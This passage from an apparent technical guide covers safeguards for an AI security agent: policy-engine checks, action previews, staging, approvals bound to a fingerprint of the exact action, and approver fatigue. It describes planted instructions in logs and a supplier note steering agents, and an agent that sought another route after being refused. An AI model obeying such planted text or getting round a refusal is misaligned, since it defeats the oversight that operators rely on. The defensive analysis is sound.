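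| Result | Agent alone | Format check only | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action on real threats | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Wrong or destructive action on harmless cases | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Wrong or destructive action on trap cases | 22% | 18% | 0% |

The format check achieved little by itself, because a harmful proposal can be correctly formatted. The source-trust check seems to have mattered much more. Eight of the ten planted instructions succeeded when Addington switched it off, and none succeeded when it was on.

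However, these numbers don't fit together well. Eight successes across the 15 trap cases would be a violation rate of at least 53%, yet the agent with no protection had a rate of only 22%. The 14% for harmless cases is also odd, since 15 cases run five times make 75 runs, and 14% of 75 is 10.5, which isn't a whole number. Addington doesn't explain either figure. The direction of the result is believable, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

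The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because the test had only 30 harmless and trap cases, and repeating a case doesn't make it a new one. Even if the 30 were typical of real incidents, a system with no failures on them could still have a true failure rate of nearly 10%. Addington also tested only the checks on individual proposals, not the quotas or the rule that keeps monitoring and login systems reachable. Those untested parts are the ones that would limit an agent that repeats a mistake. This gap is common. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that help to run networks and online services, found fairly strong evidence for agents that only read data but much less for those that change systems.

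The checks added only 54 milliseconds on average, while GPT-4 took two to five seconds to respond. Microsoft describes an attack on the company QNET in which Defender isolated a workstation 128 seconds after the first serious alert. The decision to isolate it came 102 seconds after that alert.

Missed containment may be a bigger problem. Agent-Lock blocked 6% of the valid actions against real threats. When it blocks a proposal, it returns an error to the agent and logs the block but doesn't alert anyone, so a real attack could continue until somebody reads the log.

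### Where the guarantee stops

Addington also offers a proof that the agent can't disrupt a Tier-0 asset. The engine executes only what its rules allow, and one rule blocks every disruptive action against a Tier-0 target, whatever the logs contain. An attacker who fools the model can make it propose such an action, but the engine will still block it. The argument is sound if three assumptions hold: the asset register is right about Tier-0 machines, the tools do only what they should, and the attacker can alter no more than one log record per decision and can't alter the register or Agent-Lock itself.

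The asset register is the most likely to be wrong. Agent-Lock treats any machine missing from it as Tier-0, which prevents an accidental outage on a forgotten server. This rule doesn't protect a machine listed with the wrong tier, such as a test server that somebody turned into a login server last week. Even if someone corrects the tier quickly, the engine in Addington's design could act on the old one for about two hours, because it copies the register every hour and may reuse a stored tier for another 60 minutes.

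Treating unknown machines as critical also protects attackers. If an intruder plugs an unregistered laptop into the network, Agent-Lock won't let the agent isolate it, and nobody gets an alert. The company's rule would escalate this case instead.

The assumption about tools fails whenever an action has effects beyond its named target. If a login server is one of several virtual machines on a host that the register lists as Tier-2, the Tier-0 rule lets the agent isolate the host, which stops everyone from logging in. Changing a firewall rule could also block logins without naming the login server. The reachability rule is meant to catch such cases, but it requires an accurate map of which systems depend on which, and it is one of the parts Addington didn't test.

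The proof's limit of one altered log record does not matter for Tier-0 assets, because the rule that protects them does not use the logs. It matters a great deal for all other assets, because an attacker who controls a workstation can write any number of log entries. The proof therefore does not protect the file server from being wrongly isolated.

### The cost of never touching a critical asset

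The proof covers only harm that the agent causes by acting. If an attacker has taken over a login server, a flat ban keeps the server connected until a person steps in. Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) reports that attackers breached a domain controller in more than 78% of the human-operated attacks Microsoft saw, and that a domain controller was the main machine spreading the ransomware in more than 35% of cases. In those cases, a flat ban would stop the agent from isolating the main machine spreading the ransomware, which can encrypt hundreds of machines within minutes.

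The engine should at least escalate these proposals instead of silently blocking them. The company can also give the agent a narrower action, such as the partial block of a critical asset that Microsoft introduced in AvivSharon's *Automatic attack disruption* (2025). In one case, an intruder used a manufacturer's domain controller to start encrypting other machines over the network. Defender restricted the controller and the account involved, and Microsoft says this blocked the encryption on the machines that Defender protected.

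Weaker evidence can justify a narrower action because a mistake costs less. As an invented example, suppose that wrongly isolating a domain controller costs 1,000,000, because nobody can log in, and that isolating it during a real attack prevents 500,000 of damage. By the simple threshold, the agent should isolate it only if the probability of attack is above 67%. If a partial block costs 50,000 when it is wrong and prevents 400,000 of the damage when the attack is real, the threshold falls to 11%. Microsoft doesn't report how often its partial blocks interrupt legitimate logins or fail to stop an attack, so the company deploying the agent would have to test the block on its own network before adding it to the allow list.

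Even a successful partial block leaves work for a person. A restricted domain controller still has to check logins, so an attacker may be able to keep using accounts that the defenders haven't found. In the attack on the manufacturer, the intruder had created two administrator accounts on the controller and logged in with one of them when Defender blocked the accounts already in use.

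## Previewing an action before it runs

The policy engine escalates two of the four 02:10 proposals, one to disable the backup account and one to isolate the file server. Someone now has to decide on them quickly, perhaps just after waking up. A preview lists exactly what an action will change, and what depends on those things, before the action runs. This gives the approver something definite to judge and lets software block anything other than what the approver saw.

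### What a preview has to contain

The table compares a poor preview for isolating the file server with a full one. The details are invented.

| | Poor preview | Full preview |
|---|---|---|
| Target and settings | "Isolate the file server" | Isolate FS-02, which holds the sales and finance files. Full isolation, with no exceptions and no automatic release |
| What depends on it | Nothing listed | 140 people keep work on it, and 3 have files open now. Payroll reads from it at 06:00. The dependency map covers the past 30 days |
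| Expected interruption | "Some users may be affected" | File access stops within a minute of approval and stays off until someone reconnects the server. Most of the harm starts at 08:00 |
| Evidence | "95% confident this is ransomware" | The central log shows 1,900 files changed in six minutes. The backup account logged in from a workstation it has never used before. The calendar shows no maintenance, but people forget to add it. About 9% of past alarms of this type were real. The agent isolated the workstation at 02:11, and it is too early to tell whether the changes have stopped |
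| Undo path | "Reversible" | The analyst on shift can reconnect the server in about five minutes. Unsaved work in open files may be lost for good |
| Expiry | None | Software collected these facts at 02:12. The preview expires at 02:27, or sooner if the target or the situation changes |

The settings matter because "isolation" can mean different actions. In Microsoft Defender, full isolation blocks all traffic except Defender's own essential connections, while selective isolation lets administrators exempt particular programs, addresses or services. If the agent requests full isolation and the approver thinks the payroll connection is exempt, the approver will authorize blocking a connection they meant to keep.

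Ordinary software should fill in the preview from the tool call and the company's records. If the agent writes the preview, the approver is judging the agent's description, which may leave out something important. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), 15 language models acted as approvers. They refused 30% of harmful requests when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% when they saw a card generated from the request itself. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. Human approvers may respond differently. The agent can still add its own explanation in a box labeled as the agent's.

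### Dry runs and dependency maps

A dry run lists the changes a tool would make without making them. Many commands in PowerShell, Microsoft's language for administering computers, have a "-WhatIf" option for this. Marquette's *Everything you wanted to know about ShouldProcess* gives an example in which a user does a dry run of a command to delete everything in a folder. It lists three files, including "importantfile.txt".

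A dry run is reliable only if the code behind it handles previews correctly. Marquette warns that PowerShell doesn't pass on the "-WhatIf" setting when one script module (a package of scripts) calls a function in another. The second module may then make real changes during what the user believes is a preview. The company should therefore test each dry run on something disposable before relying on it.

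Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, has a stricter design. As Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019) explains, the server puts a dry-run request through all its usual checks but doesn't save the result. It refuses the request unless every add-on that might act on it has declared that it causes no side effects during dry runs, though a declaration could still be wrong.

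Even a perfect dry run covers only the tool's own change. For the file server, it could confirm that FS-02 exists and that the request is valid, but finding out that payroll needs the server at 06:00 would take a dependency map.

People can draw such a map by hand, but it goes out of date as the systems change. Software can build one by watching network traffic, but it may miss links or attach them to the wrong machine. *Seeing Through NAT with Ripple* (Landau, Blanken and colleagues, 2025) explains that networks often rewrite the addresses on traffic, which hides the machine that is communicating. Other methods need every program to carry extra tracking software, so a program without it, such as an old payroll system, doesn't appear on the map. The paper's tool, Ripple, solves the address problem by adding an identifier to one packet in each connection. In most of nine test scenarios, it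 found every dependency and reported no false ones, but the test applications had only 16 to 34 dependencies each.

Rarely used links are a bigger problem for containment. *Zero-Instrumentation Dependency Discovery for Guided Microservice Migration Using eBPF* (2026) describes a tool that mapped 20 services from three minutes of traffic. The test sent requests at a steady rate along known routes, and the paper offers no evidence about rarely used ones. Three minutes of traffic at noon would miss a nightly backup, for example. The company should record traffic for at least one full business cycle, which means a month if payroll runs monthly. The preview should also show the period covered, because an empty list means only that no dependents were observed in that period.

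### Simulation on a copy of the network

A map of what is connected to the file server doesn't show what would happen if the server disappeared. Some systems try to predict this on a digital twin, a virtual copy of the network. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a SOC system that tries each containment action in a "Response Sandbox" before executing it. The sandbox mirrors the network's layout and checks for cascading failures, such as those caused by quarantining the only working DNS server, which turns names into network addresses. The system then adds an impact report to the incident record for later analysis, but an approver would need to see the report before deciding.

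This is a sensible design, but the paper doesn't test it. Its four evaluations cover other parts of the system:

- **Loading data:** the system loaded 24 million login records in 14.2 minutes.
- **Raising alerts:** it raised an alert within 2.5 seconds in each of 50 trials.
- **Detecting attacks:** on eight days of unseen records, its precision was 0.91, meaning that 91% of what it flagged was an attack, and it found 87% of the attacks.
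- **Making a recommendation:** the median time from the first sign to a recommendation on the analyst's screen was 6.3 seconds.

The paper's breakdown of those 6.3 seconds has no entry for the sandbox, so it doesn't show how much delay a simulation would add. The results also provide little evidence about whether the system chooses safe containment actions, because none of the five steps available to the trained component isolates anything. Four gather information, and one ends the investigation with a verdict.

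Gao, Li and Hammar (2026), in *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning*, went further and built a replica of a five-server network. Their system decides which server to repair first using simulation, a simplified model that takes little enough compute to try many plans. It then tests the commands using emulation, which reproduces the real systems' behavior closely enough to run them. Across three attack scenarios, the system raised the recovery rate by 33.6% compared with leading general-purpose models. The whole system produced that gain, including its planner and a model trained on 68,000 incidents, so the figure doesn't measure how much the trial runs helped.

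Gao and colleagues also note that accurate simulators are rarely available in practice. The company would struggle to keep an up-to-date copy of 2,000 workstations, and no copy would include the finance team's deadline tomorrow morning. It could instead copy a few important servers and test isolating each one in the copy every month. The preview at 02:10 could then show the latest test result and its date, so nobody would have to wait for a simulation.

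### Staging

Staging runs the agent's work for real but holds back the effects until software has checked them. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, built a system that does this for a whole task at a time:

1. When the agent changes or deletes a file, Cordon makes the change in a shadow copy. The agent sees the new version, but the real file stays as it was.
2. When the agent tries to send a message or call an outside service, Cordon puts the request in an outbox.
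3. Cordon checks the file changes and waiting requests together, including which earlier results each one came from.
4. It then applies the changes and releases the requests, or discards them all. If an action needs a person's approval, it waits.

Previewing an action can reveal effects that aren't obvious from the command. In one test, an agent ran a cleanup command inside a folder it was allowed to use. The staged result contained more deletions than the policy allowed, so Cordon discarded them before they affected any real files.

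Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. Without protection, the harmful effect went through every time. Cordon stopped it before it happened in all 45, while versions of existing defences stopped it in 14. The comparison somewhat favours Cordon, because its developers built the workflows around the kinds of risk it targets and made their own versions of the rival defences. When every approval request was granted, the average task took 31.4 seconds with Cordon, including the wait for approval, and 25.6 seconds without it. Excluding that wait, tasks were about a quarter shorter with Cordon, which Chen and colleagues attribute to cutting off unsafe runs early. In each of 15 further runs in which an agent had made a mistake, Cordon undid the staged changes and the work could continue.

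The paper reports no tests of some other parts of Cordon's design. Each approval is meant to apply to only one object, action, destination and period. The experiments used preset policies that approved requests, rejected them or did some of each, and none tested whether an approval could be reused for something else. The paper also describes how Cordon should recover if it crashes halfway through applying changes, but the recovery tests covered only agents' failed steps.

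Cordon can't recall a message after releasing it, and it can't stage changes made by tools it doesn't support. This limits its use at 02:10, because isolating the file server takes a single request to an outside console. Cordon could hold that request, but there would be no effects to inspect until it was sent. Staging is better suited to a cleanup script or to an email to a supplier that might reveal the investigation to an attacker.

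Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, show why it is worth checking an action's effects as well as the request. In their example, an application approves marking an invoice as paid, but a database rule automatically adds a notification whenever an invoice changes, so the update has an effect the application didn't approve. Their system, EffectMatch, makes the update in a form the database can still cancel, lists every change, and saves the update only if the list matches what the application approved.

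EffectMatch stopped all 27 faulty updates in a test on three database tasks with hidden faults, such as an extra change or a wrong value. A rule that checked only the requests let all 27 through. But if a system can't hold changes for inspection, EffectMatch can only check afterwards whether the result matches what was approved, and block later steps if it doesn't. A console that isolates a machine as soon as it receives the request is one such system. The preview for the file server is therefore a prediction, and the company should check it against what happens once the server is offline.

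### Starting with one machine

Suppose the agent finds the same suspicious program on 40 workstations and proposes isolating all of them. If the request is for "every machine running this program", the number could grow between the preview and the action. The preview should list the 40 machines by name, and the approval should cover only those.

It is safer to preview and isolate one machine first, then compare the result with the preview. *STAIR* (2026), a planning system for incident response, makes a similar comparison by running one action at a time, with the same checks before and after each one. This shows whether the action helped, as well as whether the command succeeded. The planning component has no access to the checks, so it can't choose actions just to pass them.

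After isolating a workstation, the company could check whether it is off the network, whether the console can still reach it, and whether anything else has stopped working. The first machine also has to resemble the others. Testing an office desktop that reconnects easily reveals little about a laptop that depends on a virtual private network, so the company should try one of each.

The company can then widen the action in capped steps, for example to 10 machines and then to all 40, with a new preview at each step. By the earlier estimates, wrongly isolating all 40 would cost 16,000, while wrongly isolating only the first machine would cost 400 and might expose the mistake. But an infected workstation left connected could cost 40,000, so the pause between steps should last only a minute or two. The pause could last a day for wiping, because waiting costs little once the machines are isolated.

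The cap has to count machines across all the agent's requests. Otherwise, a request for 40 machines that the cap would block could pass as 40 requests for one machine each. The company's limit of five isolations an hour already works this way.

The company has only one file server, so it can start with a narrower setting but not with fewer servers. For example, it can use selective isolation that keeps the payroll connection open, then request full isolation if files keep changing. Full isolation needs its own preview because it would also stop payroll.

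### Tying the approval to the preview

A preview protects nobody if the agent can change the action after the approver has agreed to it. A bound approval prevents this by being valid only for the exact action, target and settings that the approver saw. Kodathala and colleagues built a system that works roughly as follows:

1. A gateway that the agent can't reach stores the exact tool call and generates the preview from it.
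2. It calculates a fingerprint of the call, a short code that changes if any detail changes.
3. The approver's phone signs that fingerprint.
4. The gateway runs only the stored call, only once, and only before the approval expires.

If the agent replaced FS-02 with another server, or selective isolation with full isolation, the fingerprint would no longer match and the gateway would block the action.

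In the simulated trials, attempts to run a different action from the one approved always succeeded when the approval wasn't tied to a particular action, and never when it was fully bound. This is expected, since a bound approval can't be used for anything else. Kodathala and colleagues also audited ten existing systems for running agents, with more surprising results. They could check for binding in eight of the systems, and in four of those, the action could change after approval. All the approvers in the study were simulations or language models, so it shows how well binding works but not how often people notice a bad request.

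### Checking again before the action runs

Binding guarantees that the action is the one the approver saw, but the reasons for it may have changed. Suppose the approver disables the backup account at 02:16 and approves isolating the file server at 02:20. On the earlier estimates, disabling the account could reduce the remaining damage enough to raise the threshold for isolating the server from 17% to 67%. The approval still matches the request, but the case for isolating the server is much weaker. EffectMatch also ties each approval to the current state of the task. If an application approves a payment and then blocks the supplier, the approval lapses.

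*Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) measured how often approvals go stale in five simulated systems, including a sensor network and a service that assigns jobs to computers. Of the actions that were acceptable when checked, between 3.4% and 24.7% had become unacceptable eight simulator steps later. A simulator step doesn't correspond to a fixed number of minutes, and none of the five systems dealt with security, so these rates don't predict what would happen at the company. They do show that an approval that was right when someone gave it can be wrong by the time software uses it, even without an attacker.

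They reduced the problem by estimating how long each approval would stay valid:

time left = distance from the limit / recent rate of change

with a maximum so that a quiet period doesn't produce an approval that lasts for hours. Suppose the company allows this approval to stand only while fewer than 20 people are using the file server. At 02:12 there are 3, and the number has been changing by about one every two minutes. The estimate is 17/0.5, or 34 minutes, which the company's maximum cuts to 15. At 07:50 there are 12 people and two more arrive each minute, so the approval should last only 8/2, or four minutes.

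With this method, the share of approvals that went stale fell to between 0% and 1.8%. Shraga and colleagues compared performance in only one simulator, where the method left the average score at −960, while a fixed time limit lowered it to −1,200. The delay should be measured from when software collects the facts, because it includes the approver's reading time. The estimate can still be wrong if something changes suddenly, so the policy engine should also recheck the conditions just before it acts.

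After an action is approved, the company should recheck only what could change the decision. For the file server, that could be the server's role, the number of people using it, whether files are still changing, and whether someone has disabled the backup account. The engine shouldn't cancel an approval over every change, because the count of altered files may rise every second during an attack, and a new request each time would keep the server connected while the approver answered one request after another.

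Another agent's actions can also make an approval stale. Suppose the company never wants more than two servers isolated at once, and one already is. While the approver reads the preview for FS-02, a second agent isolates a different server. Isolating FS-02 would now break the limit, although it was within the limit when the engine sent the request. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the same problem with a shared spending limit. The engine can either reserve a place for FS-02 while the approver decides or check the limit again when the answer arrives. A reservation guarantees that there will still be room for FS-02, but it could block a more urgent isolation while the approver is asleep. For containment, it is probably better to check again and, if the action would now exceed the limit, send the approver a new preview that includes the other server.

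## Designing human approval that catches mistakes

Even with the facts in the preview, the person deciding at 02:12 whether to isolate the file server can make the wrong decision. When the company calculated whether asking for approval was worthwhile, it guessed that an approver would wrongly agree to 20% of needless isolations and wrongly refuse 10% of justified ones. Studies from 2026 suggest that the 20% figure was too low, and that the real rate depends heavily on what the approver sees.

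### Which actions need approval, and whose

The company should ask a person only when the answer is likely to justify the delay. The policy engine therefore escalates only two of the four 02:10 proposals, those for the file server and the backup account. Escalating the other two would distract the approver with questions the company has already settled.

The approver should know both the affected service and the security tool. A SOC analyst can judge the unusual login but may not know that the finance team has a deadline in the morning. The administrator who runs the file server probably does, and might also recognise the suspicious program as a colleague's maintenance job. The request to isolate the server should therefore go to that administrator, with the analyst on hand to explain the evidence. The request to disable the backup account should go to whoever runs the backups, because that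 person knows how long the company can safely go without a backup.

People who know a service best may also have a stake in whether a containment action is approved. In their 2026 position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend that nobody who benefits from an agent's output should oversee it. With containment, approvers often have a reason to refuse instead, as when an administrator has to keep the file server running. The company can reduce the pressure to refuse by agreeing in advance not to blame anyone for an outage caused by an action they approved on reasonable evidence.

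The approver could also be part of the incident. If an attacker has taken over the backup administrator's account, an approval request sent to that account may reach the attacker. The policy engine should skip any approver whose account or computer appears in the evidence.

### When two people should agree

After the Stryker attack in March 2026, CISA (2026) urged organisations to require a second administrator's approval for high-impact actions such as wiping devices. In its guidance for banks, the US bank examiners' council already expects more than one privileged user to approve certain administrative changes, according to American Banker's *Iran-linked cyberattack prompts Microsoft Intune warnings*.

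Microsoft's *Use Access policies to require Multi Admin Approval* describes how this works in Intune, the tool that the Stryker attackers used:

1. The company chooses a kind of action to protect, such as wiping, and names a group of approvers.
2. When an administrator requests a wipe, Intune holds the request until a different account in that group approves it.
3. The first administrator returns and selects "Complete", and only then does the wipe go ahead.

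Intune doesn't notify approvers, so Microsoft suggests contacting them directly about urgent requests. A request expires only after 30 days without progress, by which time the facts behind a containment action would be out of date. Microsoft (2026) also advises companies to decide who can approve during an incident, how quickly they must answer, and which emergency route people can use, provided someone reviews the change afterwards.

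Microsoft designed this feature to stop an attacker who controls one administrator's account. It can also catch honest mistakes, but it causes more justified wipes to be refused. Suppose each approver wrongly agrees to 24% of mistaken wipes and wrongly refuses 14% of justified ones. If two approvers judge independently, both will agree to only about 6% of the mistaken wipes, but at least one will refuse 26% of the justified ones. That tradeoff is worthwhile for wiping, because an isolated workstation can be wiped later, but not for the file server, where a wrong refusal leaves an attack running. The second approver should decide without seeing the first one's answer, since otherwise the two judgements are unlikely to be independent.

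An agent and one approver don't count as two people. In the 02:10 case, the responder who has checked the copies of the workstation's memory and disk can request the wipe in the morning, and another administrator can approve it.

The company should also check that the rule covers requests made by software. AdminDroid's *How to Prevent Accidental Device Wipes in Microsoft Intune*, a vendor's guide, warns that programs acting under their own permissions, rather than on behalf of a signed-in user, bypass the second approval. Microsoft says the rule also applies to actions that arrive through Intune's programming interface, but doesn't say whether that includes actions by such programs. An agent may well have its own permissions, so the company should test this by using the agent's credential to request a wipe of a spare machine.

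CISA's *Enable Multiple Administrative Approval (MAA) for Access Policies CM0111* lists two further drawbacks. The extra step delays changes, and a badly chosen group of approvers may allow changes that should not be made.

### What the approver sees

An approval screen can show an action accurately and still hide what is wrong with it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Text planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file.

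One study tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six of them about harmful requests, for a total of 960. The first screen was an ordinary prompt with a short description. The second added the exact details of the tool call. The third added the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined consequence, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor.

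The last column of the table is a new calculation for the 02:10 case. It applies the earlier formula for the cost of asking about the file server to each screen's error rates, assuming a 9% chance of attack.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time | Expected cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 22,400 |
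| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 18,400 |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 14,900 |
| Statement of consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 12,200 |

Ignoring the alarm has an expected cost of 18,000. If the company's approvers made mistakes at these rates, waking someone to read an ordinary prompt would be worse than ignoring the alarm, but waking them to read either of the two fuller screens would be better.

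Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the further gain from stating the consequences is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimated that stating the consequences cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the plausible range ran from a cut of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

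The error rates might be quite different in a SOC. The volunteers came from social media, the tasks involved email, documents and purchasing, and half of the requests were harmful. An approver who sees a bad request once a month may be much less alert, though one who knows the file server well might do better.

For the file server, the statement of consequences should include both the interruptions listed in the preview and the fact that the agent has already isolated the workstation that was changing the files. That fact is easy to miss in a log, but it greatly affects how much isolating the server would help. Salerno, Gao and colleagues also recommend in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) that a prompt show whether and how someone can undo the action, with a stronger warning if nobody can.

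Commands are especially hard to judge from their text. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the approval prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script can look routine even though the script could do almost anything. In 80 reports, users had let the agent proceed without asking.

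### Rules that only postpone the decision

A company could reduce the number of questions by setting rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the tasks the user had set, and seven, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks.

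One group approved or refused each of the 18 actions. In the second group, an AI model allowed eight actions and sent the other ten to the participant for a decision. The third group wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Arrangement | Overstepping actions approved when the agent asked | All overstepping actions that went ahead |
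|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| AI model decides which actions to ask about | 46.1% | 46.1% |
| User's own rules | 66.8% | 60.4% |

The 66.8% isn't directly comparable with the other two approval rates, because people in the third group saw a request only if they had chosen "ask" for that category. Those who had chosen "never" would probably have refused more often, but they weren't asked. The third group still did worst in the final column, which avoids this problem by counting every overstepping action, including those the rules allowed or blocked automatically.

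Even that comparison doesn't show that writing rules makes people careless. Yan assigned people at random at first but later recruited more people for the third group alone, and these later recruits made up about half of that group. The result was similar when Yan analysed only the earlier participants, although just 16 of them had written rules. The three arrangements also differed in several ways, so the study can't show which difference mattered.

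The rules explain much of this, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which left the decision for later. For private data, "never" would have blocked every overstepping action without stopping any necessary one, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". People in all three groups felt about equally in control, so the company shouldn't rely on its approvers' impression that the arrangement is working.

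The same thing can happen with containment. A policy that marks every difficult action "ask" leaves the hardest decisions to whoever is available at 02:10. The company has avoided this for two of the four proposals by blocking wipes and giving standing approval for isolating ordinary workstations. A standing approval is permission given in advance for a narrow kind of action within recorded limits.

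### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar requests. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. A tired approver may not read the preview, while one with automation bias may read it and still assume the agent is right.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work, then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, though 76.6% said they looked more closely at riskier requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. These answers are self-reported, so people may be less careful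 than they say.

One interviewee refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and used another method. Similarly, an agent that has been refused permission to isolate the file server could try to block its traffic with a firewall rule. The company's policy engine should apply a refusal to every action that would have much the same effect on the same target. It should also block repeat requests until there is new evidence, because an approver may give in after being asked several times.

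Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled what fatigue could do to an approval system. The model uses 125 proposed actions by coding agents, many of them deliberately hard to judge. An AI model scores each action for risk, and the system sends those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The chance that the reviewer judges a request correctly is

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

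Here n is the number of requests the reviewer has handled, and C is the number they can handle before they tire. If C is 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests. Reliability then falls to 60% by the 45th request and to its minimum of 20% by the 65th.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the system sends everything |
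|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action to the reviewer lets more dangerous ones through, because harmless requests tire the reviewer before some of the dangerous ones arrive. An attacker could cause this fatigue deliberately by generating harmless requests. In Turan's simulation, when a system sent 88% of harmless actions to the reviewer, a hidden malicious action had a 40% chance of approval after 50 harmless ones. When a system sent 26%, that chance stayed at zero until there were about 100 harmless actions. The company therefore has reason to investigate a sudden rise in requests at night, which could be a sign of attack.

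Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and the result follows almost directly from that assumption. If the simulated reviewer had a capacity of 125, they would judge every action correctly, and sending them every action would be the safest policy. The model shows why a company should find out how quickly its approvers tire, but the company can't get that rate from the model.

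The closest human data come from code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects, by 400 reviewers who had each done at least ten. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last tenth, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people did not rise over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

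Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, with reviewers paying less attention as agents' code became familiar. But the agents may also have improved, and the study did not measure the code's quality. The fall in comments is weaker evidence than it looks, because approving code probably takes fewer comments than asking for changes. The median response time also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, although most of that was probably time in a queue.

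These findings make it plausible that approvers become less careful over months. They don't show how attention changes over one night or how many bad requests people miss as a result, so they can't be used to check Turan's curve.

### How many requests one approver can handle

The company can make a rough estimate from the time available:

requests per night = minutes available / minutes per request

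Suppose an analyst on an eight-hour night shift can spend a quarter of it, or 120 minutes, on approvals. At 33 seconds each, the median for the statement of consequences, the analyst could handle about 220 requests. This is far too many to plan for, because the volunteers had everything on one screen, while an analyst may need to open the logs, call a colleague and then return to interrupted work. At five minutes per request, the limit is 24.

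The earlier example had 22 alarms across the company's 2,000 workstations. If they all came in one night and each led to two requests, one about an account and one about a server, the analyst would need 220 minutes to review them. Putting both requests from an incident on one screen might cut this to about 110 minutes, because the analyst would need to understand the evidence only once per incident. The screen should still have separate buttons, so the analyst can disable the account without also isolating the server.

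If there are still too many requests, the company should drop those where asking helps least. Given the error rates for the statement of consequences, asking about the file server when the chance of attack is 9% saves about 5,800 compared with doing nothing. At 6%, it saves only about 650.

A nightly total of requests doesn't show how many arrive at once. During a real attack, 12 requests might arrive within a few minutes, and at five minutes each the last answer would come an hour later. By the earlier estimates, waiting that long could do more harm than isolating the file server immediately. The company therefore needs a second approver for busy periods, and the queue should start with the requests where delay would do the most harm.

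The time limit doesn't account for approvers' attention, which may run out sooner. The company can measure this by comparing approvers' error rates early and late in a shift. Someone the system wakes at 02:12 probably needs a much lower limit than an analyst already at work.

### Signs that approval is failing

Mitchell and colleagues suggest several warning signs that a company can look for in its approval records. Most of them have innocent explanations too.

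| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What the company can check |
|---|---|---|
| Approvers answer faster than they could have read the preview | They already knew about the incident | Whether they opened any of the evidence |
| They almost never refuse | The policy engine already blocks most bad requests | A sample of past approvals, judged again by someone else |
| They spend no longer on complicated requests | The preview makes the complicated ones easy to understand | Whether they can explain a recent decision |
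| They stop asking questions when the stakes are high | The evidence was unusually clear | Whether the preview answered the obvious questions |
| They approve planted test requests | The test was unrealistic or unclear | Whether other approvers miss the same test |

In Yan's study, people who approved every action spent an average of about eight seconds on each. That may be enough for a request to buy a lounge pass, but few people could properly read the file server's preview in that time.

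Planted test requests give the most direct evidence, because the company knows the right answer to each one. For example, it could plant a request to isolate FS-02 that cites log entries from a different server. The policy engine must discard any approval of a test request so that the real server is unaffected. Some test requests should deserve approval, since an approver who refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

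One approver can't take enough tests to prove much. Someone who catches all ten bad requests in a test could still miss up to 26% of bad requests in the long run. The company will probably have to combine results from several approvers. It should suspend the tests during a serious incident.

When approval is failing, the first remedy is to send fewer and clearer requests. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks, rotating people between tasks, and regular practice at doing the work without AI. Approvers can record their own view of the evidence before seeing the agent's recommendation, which makes it less likely to sway them. This takes time, so it suits a morning decision about wiping better than an urgent isolation. Yu and colleagues suggest adding a second check when someone approves many requests in a row, and showing reviewers how their approval rate has changed alongside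 defects found later.

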